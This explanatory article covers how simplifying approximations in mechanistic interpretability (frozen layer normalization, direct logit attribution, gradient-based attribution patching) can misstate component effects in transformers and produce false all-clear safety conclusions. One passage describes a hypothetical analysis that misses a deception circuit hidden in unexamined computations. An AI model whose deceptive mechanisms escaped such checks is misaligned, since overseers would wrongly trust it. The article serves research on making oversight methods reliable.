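# When simplifying approximations in mechanistic analysis lead to wrong safety conclusions

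## Which approximations does mechanistic analysis rely on?

Mechanistic analysis, also known as mechanistic interpretability, is the study of how the computations of a neural network's internal parts produce its behavior. Ordinary testing only compares the network's inputs with its outputs. Researchers have used mechanistic analysis to work out how a language model recalls a fact or chooses a name. They also hope to use it to answer safety questions, such as whether a model still has a capability that its developers tried to remove.

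The calculation inside a language model is too large to follow in full, so analysts almost always simplify it first. They hold a varying quantity constant, estimate an effect from a slope instead of measuring it, replace a signal with its average, or study a simpler network instead of the real one. These simplifications are often harmless, but they sometimes produce a wrong account of the model, which can then support a claim that the model is safe.

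### The parts of a transformer

Almost all current language models are transformers. A transformer receives text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives every token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit, for how likely it is to come next. The softmax function converts the logits into probabilities, and the difference between two logits determines the ratio of their probabilities.

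Each token enters the network as a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. Every layer reads from this vector and adds its own output to it, and the running total at each token position is the residual stream. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, likened it to a communication channel, since it does no processing of its own. Leaving normalization aside, the residual stream after L layers is

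residual stream = token embedding + (attention₁ + MLP₁) + … + (attention_L + MLP_L)

Mechanistic analysis looks feasible largely because of this sum. If the final vector is a total of separate contributions, an analyst can try to work out how much each component contributed. A component is any part that the analyst can study or alter separately, such as an attention head, a neuron, or a whole layer.

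Attention heads move information between token positions. Each head computes a set of weights over the current and earlier positions, called the attention pattern, which determines how much it reads from each one. It then applies a fixed linear map to the vectors at those positions, which determines what it copies. Elhage and colleagues stressed that an analyst can study these two operations separately. For a given pattern, the head's output is a linear function of the residual stream, and the only nonlinearity is in computing the pattern.

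A multilayer perceptron (MLP) layer processes each position separately. It multiplies the position's vector by a matrix, passes each resulting number through a nonlinear function, and projects the result back into the residual stream. The intermediate numbers are the layer's neurons. Because of the nonlinear function, an analyst can't compute the layer's output from its input by matrix multiplication alone.

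Normalization comes before each layer's reading of the residual stream, and once more before the final output. GPT-2 and many other models use layer normalization, which turns the vector x at a position into

(x − mean of x) ÷ (standard deviation of x) × learned weights + learned biases

Elhage and colleagues showed that everything in normalization except the division is a fixed operation that an analyst can fold into the neighboring weights without loss. The division can't be folded in because the divisor depends on the whole residual stream vector, and therefore on the output of every component that has written to it. After the last normalization, an output matrix (the "unembedding") converts the residual stream into logits.

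### A standing example: indirect object identification

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien et al., 2022) set out to explain how GPT-2 Small, a 2019 OpenAI model, performs a task called indirect object identification (IOI). The model has 12 layers of 12 attention heads each, which is tiny by present standards. In IOI, it is given a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the store ...", whose natural next word is the indirect object, "Mary". The task has since become one of the most studied in the field.

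Wang and colleagues scored the model by its logit difference, which is the logit of the correct name minus the logit of the other name. The difference averaged 3.56 across 100,000 sentences, equivalent to odds of about 35 to 1 for the correct name, and the correct name had the higher logit in 99.3% of them.

They then traced the behavior to a circuit, a subset of the model's components and connections said to carry out a given behavior. Their circuit has 26 attention heads. "Duplicate token" heads detect that "John" has occurred before. "S-inhibition" heads (S for subject) use that signal to turn later heads' attention away from "John". "Name mover" heads attend to the remaining name and copy it to the output. Four other groups of heads support or oppose this process, including two heads that make the correct answer less likely. The circuit leaves out the MLP layers, which Wang and colleagues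 kept running unchanged. In a preliminary test, however, the model could not do the task once they had removed all the MLP layers after the first.

### Activation patching, the exact intervention

The standard way to find out whether a head matters is activation patching. On the IOI task it goes like this:

1. Choose a clean prompt, such as the sentence above, and a corrupted prompt that differs in the respect of interest. Writing "Mary gave a drink to" in the second half makes "John" the right answer.
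2. Run the model on the corrupted prompt and save its activations, the values that its components put out.
3. Run the model on the clean prompt, but overwrite one head's output with the saved value and let every later layer recompute.
4. Record the change in the logit difference, then repeat for the next head.

In symbols, with m for the score and i for the component:

effect of i = m(clean run with i patched) − m(clean run)

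Activation patching measures a component's effect exactly, because the model recomputes every later head, MLP layer and normalization divisor from the patched value. Researchers therefore use it to judge methods that need less compute. However, it needs a separate run for each component on each prompt. Even in a model as small as GPT-2 Small, testing each of the 144 heads at each position of one 15-token sentence takes 2,160 runs.

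"Exact" also has a narrow meaning here. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) explains this with a simple case. Suppose two heads carry the same signal and either one suffices. Overwriting one of them with its corrupted value changes nothing, because the other still supplies the signal, but copying the clean value of either head into a corrupted run restores the right answer. If the behavior needs both heads, the results reverse. The two experiments can disagree even when both are done correctly, because patching corrupted values into a clean run tests whether a component is necessary, while patching clean values into a corrupted run tests whether it is sufficient.

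### Scoring a whole circuit

To test a circuit, analysts ablate everything outside it, which means removing the information in those components by overwriting their outputs, and check how much of the behavior survives. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark for mechanistic methods, define the resulting faithfulness score as

faithfulness = (circuit score − fully ablated score) ÷ (full model score − fully ablated score)

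The "fully ablated" model has every component overwritten. A value of 1 means the circuit alone matches the full model's score, and 0 means it only matches the fully ablated model's score.

Wang and colleagues used a plain difference instead. Their circuit fell 0.46 short of the full model's score of 3.56, so it reached 87% of the original performance. The equivalent ratio depends on the fully ablated model's score. It would also be 0.87 (3.10 ÷ 3.56) if that score were 0, but would drop to 0.82 (2.10 ÷ 2.56) if it were 1. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) documents that the choice of ablation also changes the faithfulness score. *Slaying the Hydra* (2026) adds that faithfulness measures what a circuit can support, which may differ from what the intact model depends on.

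### The approximations and their appeal

Analysts depart from the exact intervention, or from the original model, in five common ways.

| Approximation | What it discards | Why analysts accept it |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen normalization: treat the divisor as a constant | The divisor's dependence on the components under study | Each logit becomes a plain sum of contributions |
| Gradients in place of interventions | Curvature: effects out of proportion to the size of the change | One backward pass covers every component |
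| Ablation values: put zero, an average or another input's value in place of a component's output | The component's information on this prompt, and sometimes the realism of the model's internal state | Removing a component requires some substitute, and zeros and averages need no matched prompt |
| Attention-only and simplified models | MLP layers, and often normalization and biases | The algebra becomes tractable from input to output |
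| Sparse replacement models with frozen attention | The reasons for the attention pattern, and whatever the replacement layers fail to reproduce | The parts are easier to label, and their direct effects on one another are linear |

Direct logit attribution relies on frozen normalization. An analyst passes one component's output through the frozen divisor and the output matrix to get its contribution to a logit. Wang and colleagues left out the final normalization altogether when they compared head outputs with the directions for particular names. They reported in a footnote that attempts to include it were complicated and gave similar results. Analysts often accept an approximation because they checked it in one setting and found no problem.

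The use of gradients has the name attribution patching. A gradient is the slope of the score with respect to an activation, and the method extends that slope in a straight line:

estimated effect of i = gradient of m at i · (corrupted activation of i − clean activation of i)

Attribution patching estimates the effect of a patch using the first-order term of a Taylor expansion. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) obtains the estimates for all connections in a model from two forward passes and one backward pass, which takes far less computation than patching each connection separately. But a real patch changes an activation by a finite amount, and the linear estimate ignores any curvature over that change, as *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (2026) points out.

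Projects differ in what they substitute for a component's output when they ablate it. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) reports that some use zeros, some use dataset averages and some use values from another input. It also reports the objection that zeros and averages push the model into states it would never reach by itself. Wang and colleagues preferred averages to zeros, reasoning that zero is an arbitrary value and that later components may rely on an earlier component's average output as a constant offset.

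Researchers use simplified models for a different reason. Elhage and colleagues studied transformers with at most two layers and no MLP layers, partly because they had made much less progress on MLP layers than on attention. They called this omission a major weakness of their work. They also left out normalization and biases for clarity, which they considered a more superficial change.

Sparse replacement models try to include the MLP layers in a readable form. They use transcoders, auxiliary networks that imitate a layer's computation using features, only a few of which are active at a time. Ideally, each feature corresponds to a concept that a person can name. (The related sparse autoencoder instead rewrites a single activation as a sum of such features.) *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) replaces a model's MLP layers with transcoders. For a given prompt, it holds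 the attention patterns and normalization divisors at their original values and adds back whatever the transcoders missed as "error nodes". The result is an attribution graph, a map of the linear effects between features, inputs and outputs on that prompt.

An attribution graph therefore combines several of the table's approximations. With the error terms included, its outputs exactly match the original model's on the prompt being analyzed. Ameisen and colleagues warned that matching outputs do not guarantee the same mechanism, and compared this to a Taylor approximation, which agrees with a function near one point and diverges further away.

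### From an approximation to a decision

An approximation influences a deployment decision through several steps. It produces numbers, such as the estimated effect of each attention head, which the analyst uses to make a mechanistic claim that certain heads carry out a behavior. From that claim, the analyst draws a broader safety conclusion about whether the model has, lacks or will show a dangerous property. A developer or regulator then relies on this conclusion when deciding whether to release the model, restrict it or train it further.

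An error in this chain may not affect the conclusion. If a gradient misranks two heads that both have negligible effects, the claim about the circuit stays the same, but a similar error can remove the one head that mattered. Stronger claims need a more accurate analysis. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) grades claims about features on a six-level scale, from the presence of a feature in the activations up to an explanation of the network's computation. A monitor that only has to detect a property can be useful if its hit rate is high enough, whatever the mechanism. A claim that a model contains no mechanism for deception is much higher on the scale and depends on every simplification made in the analysis.

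In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe a hypothetical team that reports finding no deception circuit after examining 30% of a model's computations. The circuit may lie in the other 70%. They raise the same worry about replacement models, which can lack a mechanism that the original model has. These gaps matter because proving absence is one of the main reasons to look inside a model. Barez and colleagues note that behavioral tests can confirm that a capability is present but not that it is missing.

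A wrong safety conclusion can be a false alarm or a false all-clear. A false alarm attributes a dangerous property to a model that lacks it. This may cause a delay or needless retraining, but it also gives people a reason to look again. A false all-clear misses a dangerous property that the model has, and usually removes that reason. An approximation may produce one of these errors more often than the other. *AtP* (2024) investigates false negatives in attribution patching, where components that matter receive a low score. In a search for dangerous mechanisms, such errors make a false all-clear more likely.

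An approximation can mislead because its estimate is inaccurate or because the intervention itself is the wrong one. With enough computing time, an analyst can measure an estimate's error by comparing it with the result of the exact intervention, but more computing time does not help if the intervention is wrong. The IOI study shows how much the choice of intervention can matter. Wang and colleagues patched the duplicate token heads and a related group with values from sentences that altered the signal for the position of the first "John". The logit difference fell by at least 88% as much as it did when they patched the S-inhibition heads. When they instead used sentences with a different name in the same position, it fell by less than 8% as much. Both measurements are exact, but an analyst who had run only the second experiment might have dismissed those heads as irrelevant to the task.

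Heimersheim and Nanda caution that patching results support claims only about behavior on the prompts used in the experiment, so even a perfectly accurate analysis of a model on harmless requests doesn't show what the same components do on dangerous ones.

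## What goes wrong when normalization is treated as a constant?

*Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) reports that interpretability researchers most commonly handle normalization by treating its divisor as a constant. They can then write a logit as a sum of contributions from the model's components, and this sum is correct for the prompt being analyzed. Reading one term as the effect of its component is misleading, though, because removing that component would also change the divisor for all the others.

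### Which parts fold into the weights

In symbols, layer normalization (LayerNorm) is

LayerNorm(x) = (x − μ) ÷ σ × γ + β

Here μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of x (with a tiny constant in σ that prevents division by zero), and γ and β are the learned weights and biases, which act entry by entry. Llama and Qwen models use a simpler variant, root mean square normalization (RMSNorm). It has no mean subtraction and no bias, as the formula in *Order-Level Attention Similarity Across Language Models* (2025) shows:

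RMSNorm(x) = x ÷ RMS(x) × γ, where RMS(x) = √((x₁² + … + x_d²) ÷ d)

Subtracting the mean is the same as multiplying by a fixed matrix, so an analyst can build it into the weights that write to the residual stream. The analyst can also build the learned γ and β into the matrix W that multiplies the normalized vector y, since W(γ × y + β) equals a rescaled W times y, plus a constant.

A fixed matrix cannot reproduce the division step in normalization. Doubling the input doubles a matrix's output but leaves the normalized result unchanged, because the divisor doubles too. The divisor also varies between tokens and prompts, so no single number can replace it exactly.

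### Credit and effect

Direct logit attribution estimates a component's direct effect, which is its effect on the logits through the residual stream alone, without any response from later components. Let r be the final residual stream, c the component's contribution to it, and W the output matrix with the learned weights folded in. Leaving constants aside, the definitions that Baroni and colleagues use are

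direct effect of c = [r ÷ divisor(r)] · W − [(r − c) ÷ divisor(r − c)] · W

direct logit attribution of c = [c ÷ divisor(r)] · W

Only the first formula recomputes the divisor after taking the component away.

Treating normalization as a constant can hide a component's effect on the logit. Suppose normalization divides a vector by its length, and the logit is the first number of the result. One component writes (3, 0) and another writes (0, 4), so the residual stream is (3, 4), its length is 5, and the logit is 3 ÷ 5 = 0.6. Direct logit attribution keeps the length fixed at 5 and credits the second component with 0 ÷ 5 = 0. But without that component, the residual stream would be (3, 0), its length would be 3, and the logit would be 1.0. The second component's true direct effect is therefore 0.6 − 1.0 = −0.4.

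The frozen credits, 0.6 and 0, add up to the logit of 0.6, but the true direct effects, 0.6 and −0.4, add up to 0.2. When the divisor can vary, an analyst generally has to choose between numbers that sum to the output and numbers that predict the effect of removing a component.

Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026), in *Surrogate Fidelity*, give an exact formula for what freezing leaves out. If an intervention changes the residual stream from h to h′, and f is the divisor, the normalized vector loses

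(h − h′) ÷ f(h) + h′ × (f(h′) − f(h)) ÷ (f(h) × f(h′))

Direct logit attribution measures only the first term. In the example, that term adds nothing to the logit, while the second changes it by 3 × (3 − 5) ÷ (5 × 3) = −0.4.

The second term also explains why freezing can seem safer than it is. Removing a component that is one tenth as long as the rest of the vector, and at right angles to it, changes the vector's length by only about half a percent. But that change rescales everything that remains, and half a percent of a large logit can exceed what the component contributes through its own direction.

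### How large the error is in real models

Baroni and colleagues measured the error in GPT-2 Small. For every attention head, on 1,000 sequences of 512 tokens, they computed both the direct logit attribution and the true direct effect on the logit of the correct next token. The average absolute difference between the two was 49% of the average size of the true effect, with a 95% confidence interval from 30% to 66%.

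They repeated the measurement on two copies of the model that had received similar further training. The copy trained with its normalization intact had an error of 58%. The other, whose LayerNorm divisors the researchers replaced with constants during training, had an error of 0%. The error must be zero in that case because the two formulas give the same result once the divisor is fixed. This confirms that the divisor accounts for the whole discrepancy.

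An average error of half the typical effect is large, but an analyst can't tell from it how often freezing gives a head the wrong sign or rank. The choice of score may also matter, because adding the same amount to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged. Part of an error in a single raw logit can therefore be irrelevant to the model's prediction. Using the difference between two logits, as in the indirect object identification study, cancels any amount added to both.

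Chlenski and colleagues found a much smaller contribution from the divisor using a difference score. They deleted parts of the prompt, such as a single sentence, and measured the change in the log-odds between two answers in Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 models. The divisor's term was 6.0% to 16.2% as large as the direct term, and it opposed the direct term in about half of cases. Deleting a sentence differs from removing one head's output because it can change what every layer computes. The two results are therefore compatible, and neither gives a general error rate for frozen normalization.

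Freezing the normalization can also leave a qualitative finding unchanged. *Shared relations, specific choices* (2026) recomputed its main effect with the final RMSNorm divisor frozen. The effect stayed positive in a Qwen2.5 model and negative in a Llama3.2 model.

Freezing the divisor may be riskiest where a few entries dominate the vector. In *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models*, Su, Sun and colleagues (2026) found entries that exceed typical values by several orders of magnitude at particular tokens in 12 public models. The models have up to 397 billion parameters, and all combine ordinary attention with alternatives that need less compute. In a vector of 4,096 numbers, one entry a thousand times larger than the rest supplies over 99% of the sum of squares, and so determines almost the entire divisor. An analyst who removed the source of that entry but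 froze the divisor would keep dividing everything else by a number that is now much too large. This problem can affect divisors inside the network as well as the final one, and attribution graphs freeze both.

Some researchers ignore the divisor's response but disclose this and test the consequences. *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* (2026) does this when scoring heads in Qwen3, Gemma-3 and OLMo-3 models. It argues that the missing factor is close to a rescaling at each output step, and that a rescaling common to all heads would not change their ranking at that step. It calls this simplification "an approximation, not an identity" and checks the results with a tuned lens, a learned translation from intermediate layers to logits.

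Normalization was also one of the main suspected causes of error in attribution patching, the gradient method. Baroni and colleagues tested this on 480 indirect object identification prompts, patching the residual stream before each layer. Attribution patching was no more accurate in the model without LayerNorm than in the fine-tuned model that kept it, with an average improvement per layer of −0.026 (standard deviation 0.082). They concluded that the errors probably come from the network's other nonlinear parts, so making the divisor constant corrects direct logit attribution but little else.

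### Neurons that act through the divisor

Real models have components like the one that wrote (0, 4) in the example. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) studied a small group of neurons in the last MLP layer, called entropy neurons or confidence neurons. Entropy measures how evenly a model spreads its probability over possible next tokens, so high entropy means low confidence. These neurons have unusually large output weights but hardly favor any token over another. Because training penalized large weights, Stolfo and colleagues inferred that the neurons did something useful.

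They traced the mechanism in GPT-2 Small as follows:

1. The output matrix turns 768 numbers into 50,257 logits, but about a dozen directions in the 768-dimensional space have almost no influence on any logit.
2. Entropy neurons write almost exclusively in those directions.
3. Their output makes the residual stream vector longer, which increases the final divisor.
4. The larger divisor shrinks the differences between logits, which makes the probabilities more even while largely preserving the order of the tokens.

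If the only rival token in the earlier example has a logit of 0, a logit of 0.6 gives the first token a probability of 65%. Without the second component, the logit of 1.0 would give it 73%. The second component therefore lowers the first token's probability without changing which token is most likely.

To test this account, Stolfo and colleagues replaced individual neurons' activations with their averages and measured the change in the model's loss (its prediction error), once with the divisor free to change and once with it frozen. For 100 randomly chosen neurons, the two results did not differ significantly. For six entropy neurons they differed substantially, and in some cases the effect with the divisor frozen was only a small fraction of the full effect. Freezing the divisor is therefore a reasonable approximation for most single neurons in that layer, but it fails badly for a few that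 have a specialized function.

This effect is clear in repeated text, where a model can usually predict the next token with great confidence. Stolfo and colleagues gave GPT-2 Small sequences of 100 tokens, each repeated once. During the repeat, they reduced one entropy neuron's activation to its average from the first half. Entropy fell by up to 70%, so this single neuron had been making the model much less certain. On ordinary text, the neuron slightly worsened correct predictions but prevented very large losses when the model was confidently wrong.

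Effects on ordinary text can be much smaller. When Baroni and colleagues removed the contextual signal from the top three confidence neurons in GPT-2 Medium, entropy fell by just over 3% and the loss changed by 0.1%. They also reported that the same procedure moved GPT-2 XL's confidence in the opposite direction from that of the smaller models.

Stolfo and colleagues found entropy neurons in several model families, including LLaMA2 7B, which uses RMSNorm. These neurons may also affect more than confidence. *Context Copying Modulation* (2025) studied models with up to 8 billion parameters and found that ablating entropy neurons changed whether a model relied on information in its prompt or on knowledge stored in its weights. The change was in the top 1% of those produced by ablating control neurons.

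An analyst who holds normalization constant and uses direct logit attribution to explain a model's certainty would list the components that raise the chosen token's logit but overlook the entropy neurons, which set the scale of all the logits. The analyst could then wrongly conclude that no component suppresses the model's confidence on a certain kind of question. This error is less likely to affect claims about which answer the model prefers, since entropy neurons rarely change the top token.

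### Taking normalization out of the model

If the divisor causes the trouble, one option is to study a model without it. Heimersheim (2024) made such a model from GPT-2 Small by training it on 500 million more tokens, as described in *You can remove GPT2's LayerNorm by fine-tuning*. Baroni and colleagues extended the method to all four GPT-2 sizes, up to 1.5 billion parameters. Removing every LayerNorm at once ruins the model, so they replaced one divisor at a time with a fixed average and trained the model between replacements. They also added a training penalty that kept the length of the residual stream vector similar across token positions.

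The average loss was only slightly higher. On a filtered set of text from The Pile, a large public collection, it was 0.03 to 0.10 above that of the best comparison model of the same size, which had a loss between 2.3 and 2.8. Longer training did not close the gap.

The averages hide two problems. The first is overconfidence. In GPT-2 Medium, average entropy fell from 2.86 to 2.53, and the average gap between the model's confidence and its accuracy grew from 0.019 to 0.034. The confidence neurons still had their characteristic weights, but removing their signal no longer had any measurable effect. Their lack of effect doesn't explain everything, however. When the researchers disabled the top three confidence neurons in the comparison version of GPT-2 Small, its entropy matched that of the model without LayerNorm, but a difference of about 0.06 in loss remained.

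The second problem is rare but extreme failure. On unfiltered text from The Pile, the mean loss of GPT-2 XL without LayerNorm was 130, compared with 2.44 for the original, although the medians were close (1.09 and 1.01). Three sequences out of 10,000 caused the difference in means. They contained tokens or combinations of tokens, such as a tab right after a line break, absent from the text used for the extra training. On some tokens the loss reached the millions. Safety questions often concern unusual inputs, where the altered model is least trustworthy as a substitute for the original.

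The altered models also differ internally from the originals. In ordinary GPT-2 Medium, the vector at the first token position grows to a length of about 3,600, far longer than at other positions. Without LayerNorm, it stays between roughly 300 and 500. The share of attention heads that place at least 30% of their attention on the first token also drops, from 55% to 45%. Baroni and colleagues advise caution in using these models as proxies for the originals. Training small models without normalization from the start carries a related risk. *Sparsity Moves Computation* (2026) reports that its small models showed the same qualitative patterns with RMSNorm, but smaller quantitative differences.

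For the final normalization, analysts can compute a component's exact direct effect without changing the model or running it again. They subtract the component's saved output from the saved residual stream, recompute the divisor and multiply by the output matrix. The main advantage of a model without LayerNorm is that its components' contributions add up to the logit, which these exact effects do not. For any component that matters to a conclusion, it makes sense to report both the exact effect and the estimate that holds the divisor constant, and to treat a large gap between them as a sign that the component acts through the divisor.

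### When later layers erase a contribution

Even with an exact divisor, direct logit attribution has a second weakness because it assumes that what a component writes to the residual stream stays there until the end. Elhage and colleagues had speculated that some components clear out old information to make room for new. In *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution*, Janiak, Rager and colleagues (2023) found a case of this in a four-layer transformer.

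Researchers tracked the output of one first-layer head by measuring how much of it remained in the residual stream at each later point. The amount stayed near 100% through the second layer, then dropped to 12% after the attention heads of the third. Six of the eight heads in that layer wrote in the opposite direction, and together they typically removed about 91% of the early head's output. When the researchers hid that output from these heads, 91% of it remained in the stream. The later heads were therefore reading the early head's output and writing its negative.

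Direct logit attribution counts the signal and its negative as two separate contributions, so the early head appears to strongly raise some token's logit and the later heads appear to lower it. Across samples of the training data, the later heads canceled about 61% of the early head's apparent contribution on average.

Janiak and colleagues then wrote four prompts to expose the problem. One was "It's in the cupboard, either on the top or on the", which the model completed with "bottom". Direct logit attribution gave the early head substantial credit for the model's preference for "bottom" over "top". But the credit hardly changed when the researchers replaced the head's input with unrelated text, so the head could not have been using the prompt to choose the answer. The same replacement sharply changed the credit of four other heads, each chosen because it had the highest score on one of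 the prompts, as expected of heads that use their input.

Recomputing the divisor would not have helped, because subtracting the early head's output from the final residual stream leaves in place the later heads' negative copy of it, which would not exist without the original. Activation patching avoids this mistake because the later heads respond to the change. Janiak and colleagues recommend using patching alongside direct logit attribution, and testing prompts with different correct answers so that spurious credit averages out. They studied one head in one small model and left open how widely the problem occurs.

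More recent work suggests that cancellation is common. Oskin (2026), in *Through the Looking Glass*, added up the contributions for and against the predicted token in 18 models. The contributions against it were a median of seven times the net total. Oskin attributes most of this opposing activity to the network keeping its residual stream organized. The opposing activity inflates any count of important components that ignores the sign of their contributions. Such a count gives between 3,000 and 200,000 components for a single prediction, while a count based on the net total gives dozens.

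Direct logit attribution is also less reliable for early components than for late ones. In a model that Oskin trained with the GPT-2 Small architecture, a signal added before the second layer kept only about a tenth of its direction by the final output, while a signal added in the last third of the network kept up to eight tenths.

Later components can reverse the apparent direction of an effect. *Shared relations, specific choices* compared each component's static attribution with a measurement of how changes passed through the network. The two had opposite signs for one MLP layer in Qwen2.5 and one attention layer in Llama3.2. An attention layer in Qwen2.5 had substantial early and late effects that nearly canceled on average, so a single total would have made it look almost inactive.

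## When does a gradient misjudge what an intervention would do?

Attribution patching assumes that the slope of the model's score at a component's current activation stays the same all the way to the patched activation. Its estimate is accurate when the score changes nearly linearly between the two. Normalization could make that change nonlinear, but the tests on models without LayerNorm suggest that most of the error comes from other parts of the network.

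### What the estimate leaves out

Let a be a component's activation on the clean prompt and δ the change that the patch makes to it. A Taylor expansion writes the true effect on the score m as

m(a + δ) − m(a) = gradient · δ + ½ δᵀHδ + remainder

The gradient is the slope of the score at a. The Hessian, H, contains the second derivatives, which describe how the gradient changes as the activation changes. If the activation is a single number, the Hessian term is half the second derivative times δ². The remainder contains the higher-order terms. Attribution patching keeps only the gradient term. Halving the size of a patch halves the gradient term but cuts the Hessian term to a quarter, so the estimate generally improves as the patch gets smaller.

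Analysts accept the error because attribution patching takes far less computation than activation patching. *AtP* calculates that DeepMind's Chinchilla 70B has 2.7 billion neuron activations on a prompt of 1,024 tokens. Testing them all would take billions of runs with activation patching, but only two runs and one backward pass with attribution patching.

A common compromise is to rank all components by their estimated effects, then run exact patching only on the top ones. The exact test reveals when the gradient has overestimated a component's effect. But if the gradient underestimates the effect, the component ranks low and nobody tests it, so attribution patching can lead to a false all-clear.

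### Saturated attention

Attention weights show how a gradient can miss a large effect. A head computes an attention score for each position, and a softmax turns these scores into weights that add up to 1. If a patch changes the score of only one position, the weight on that position is

weight = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−s))

where s is the score relative to the other positions. This function is S-shaped, with flat stretches near 0 and 1.

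Suppose that s is 5, so the weight is 0.993 and the slope is only 0.0066. For a patch that lowers s by 8, the gradient predicts a change of 0.0066 × (−8), or about −0.05. The patch actually lowers s to −3 and the weight to 0.047, a change of −0.95. The estimate captures less than 6% of the effect because it uses only the slope at s = 5, and the curve is much steeper between there and −3.

A gradient can also overestimate an effect. At s = 0 the weight is 0.5 and the slope is 0.25, so the gradient predicts that raising s by 8 will add 2.0 to the weight. The true increase is about 0.5, since a weight can't exceed 1. But the underestimates are the errors that go unchecked, and they occur when a head attends almost entirely to one position. The gradient then makes the inputs that control the head's attention look unimportant.

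*AtP* found many such cases among queries and keys, the vectors from which a head computes its attention scores. It corrects for this by recomputing the attention weights exactly for each patched query or key and using the gradient only from that point on. Doing this for all queries and keys takes less computation than two runs of the model. On a prompt about cities and countries, the fix removed most of the large underestimates among the attention components of Pythia-12B, an open 12-billion-parameter model.

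A badly chosen score can make every gradient zero. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* gives the example of KL divergence, which measures how far the model's output probabilities have moved from those of the clean run. KL divergence is zero for the clean run and can't be negative, so the clean run is a minimum, where the gradient is zero. Attribution patching would then assign an effect of zero to every component.

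### Effects that nearly cancel

Gradients can also miss a component whose effects along different paths partly cancel. Suppose a neuron raises the score by 5.0 through its direct path to the output and lowers it by 4.5 through later layers, for a total effect of 0.5. If the gradient overstates the indirect effect by just 10%, making it −4.95, the estimated total is 0.05, a tenth of the true effect.

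*AtP* counters this with GradDrop, which repeats the estimate once for each layer, each time setting the gradient through that layer to zero, and averages the absolute values. In the example, blocking the layer that carries the indirect effect gives an estimate of 5.0, so the average is further from zero. The average need not match the true effect, but it can move the neuron high enough in the ranking for someone to test it. GradDrop requires roughly one more backward pass per layer.

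The evidence for this explanation is suggestive. GradDrop sharply improved the ranks of three badly underestimated neurons in Pythia-12B. For two of them, the direct effect was 5.35 and 12.2 times the total effect, as we would expect from cancellation. The third had no direct effect, so any cancellation must have been between indirect routes. Such cancellation tends to depend on the prompt, and GradDrop helped less when the researchers averaged over many prompts.

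Both fixes can still miss important components, so *AtP* adds a statistical check. The analyst sets aside the components with the highest estimates, then patches random subsets of the rest. If one of the remaining components has a large effect, patching subsets that contain it should have a different average effect from patching subsets that don't. A significance test turns this comparison into an upper limit on the missed effects, at a chosen confidence level such as 99%. The limit assumes that component effects roughly add up and that measurements are roughly normally distributed. It can fail if components matter only in combination.

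### Good rankings from poor estimates

Early results made attribution patching look better than its individual estimates were. In 2023, *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* used it to rank the connections inside small models and compared the top-ranked ones with known circuits. On two of three tasks, attribution patching recovered those circuits better than a much slower method based on exact patching.

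The same paper then compared estimated with exact effects on a task of completing a Python function's documentation. The estimates accounted for only about a quarter of the variation in the exact effects (R-squared 0.27). The best-fitting line had a slope of 0.531, from which the paper infers that the method makes effects look about twice as large as they are. But noise could explain much of that slope. An R-squared of 0.27 corresponds to a correlation of 0.52, and a slope of about the same size implies that the estimated and exact effects had nearly equal spreads. The typical estimate was therefore unreliable rather than uniformly doubled.

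A method can rank connections well even if it estimates their effects poorly. To recover a known circuit, it only has to rank the circuit's connections above most others, so large errors in the estimated sizes of their effects may not matter. The comparison assumes that the human-made circuit is correct. The model in the documentation task had four attention layers and no MLP layers, so the nonlinear functions in MLP neurons can't have caused the disagreement.

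### Where the curvature comes from

*When Attribution Patching Lies* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) is the most detailed study of the error so far. Zhang and Wang tested models from five families, with between 124 million and 9 billion parameters, and compared the gradient estimates with exact patching. They found that the error comes mostly from how the rest of the network responds to a patch, rather than from the nonlinearity at the patched component.

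Zhang and Wang tested this on MLP neurons. The curvature of the model's final score with respect to a neuron's input was 2 to 66 times as large as the curvature of the neuron's own nonlinear function, which is easy to compute. The correlation between the two was only 0.04. When they tried to correct the estimates with the neuron's own curvature, the error rose above 750%, far worse than with no correction.

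This doesn't refute the saturation problem. For a query or key, the softmax is the next step, and recomputing it removes a large error. In their attention experiments, Zhang and Wang patched head outputs, which come after the head's own softmax. The score's nonlinearity then comes from everything that later layers do with the output, including their own attention.

The error depends heavily on what the analyst patches. The median error, relative to the true effect, was 4% to 7% for the outputs of attention heads and 42% to 45% for the whole residual stream at a position. For neurons in the two Pythia models, it was about 35% when the researchers patched the input to the nonlinear function and 4% to 6% when they patched its output. An exact patch gives the same result either way, so an analyst can avoid much of the error by patching neurons after the nonlinear function.

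Larger changes also make the estimates worse, as the Taylor expansion suggests. In Gemma-2-2B, a Google model, the median error for attention heads was 7.4% when the corrupted prompt differed by one random token, 16.1% when the replacement activations came from a different prompt, and 18.3% when they were zeros. Zhang and Wang tested much smaller changes by using a sparse autoencoder to split the residual stream of GPT-2 Small into thousands of features. The estimates for single features had a correlation of more than 0.999 with the exact effects.

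### The reliability score

An analyst would like to know which estimates to distrust before doing any exact patching. Zhang and Wang's reliability score compares the first omitted term with the estimate itself:

reliability score = |½ δᵀHδ| ÷ |gradient · δ|

A high value means low reliability, despite the measure's name. The omitted term is negligible when the value is near 0, but near 1 it is about as large as the estimate and could roughly double or cancel it.

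The full Hessian of a component with a thousand numbers would have a million entries, but computing the score requires only the Hessian's product with δ. The analyst multiplies the gradient by δ and differentiates the result, which takes one additional backward pass. The whole calculation takes a little under three times as long as attribution patching. Adding the omitted term to the original estimate also corrects it, without any further passes.

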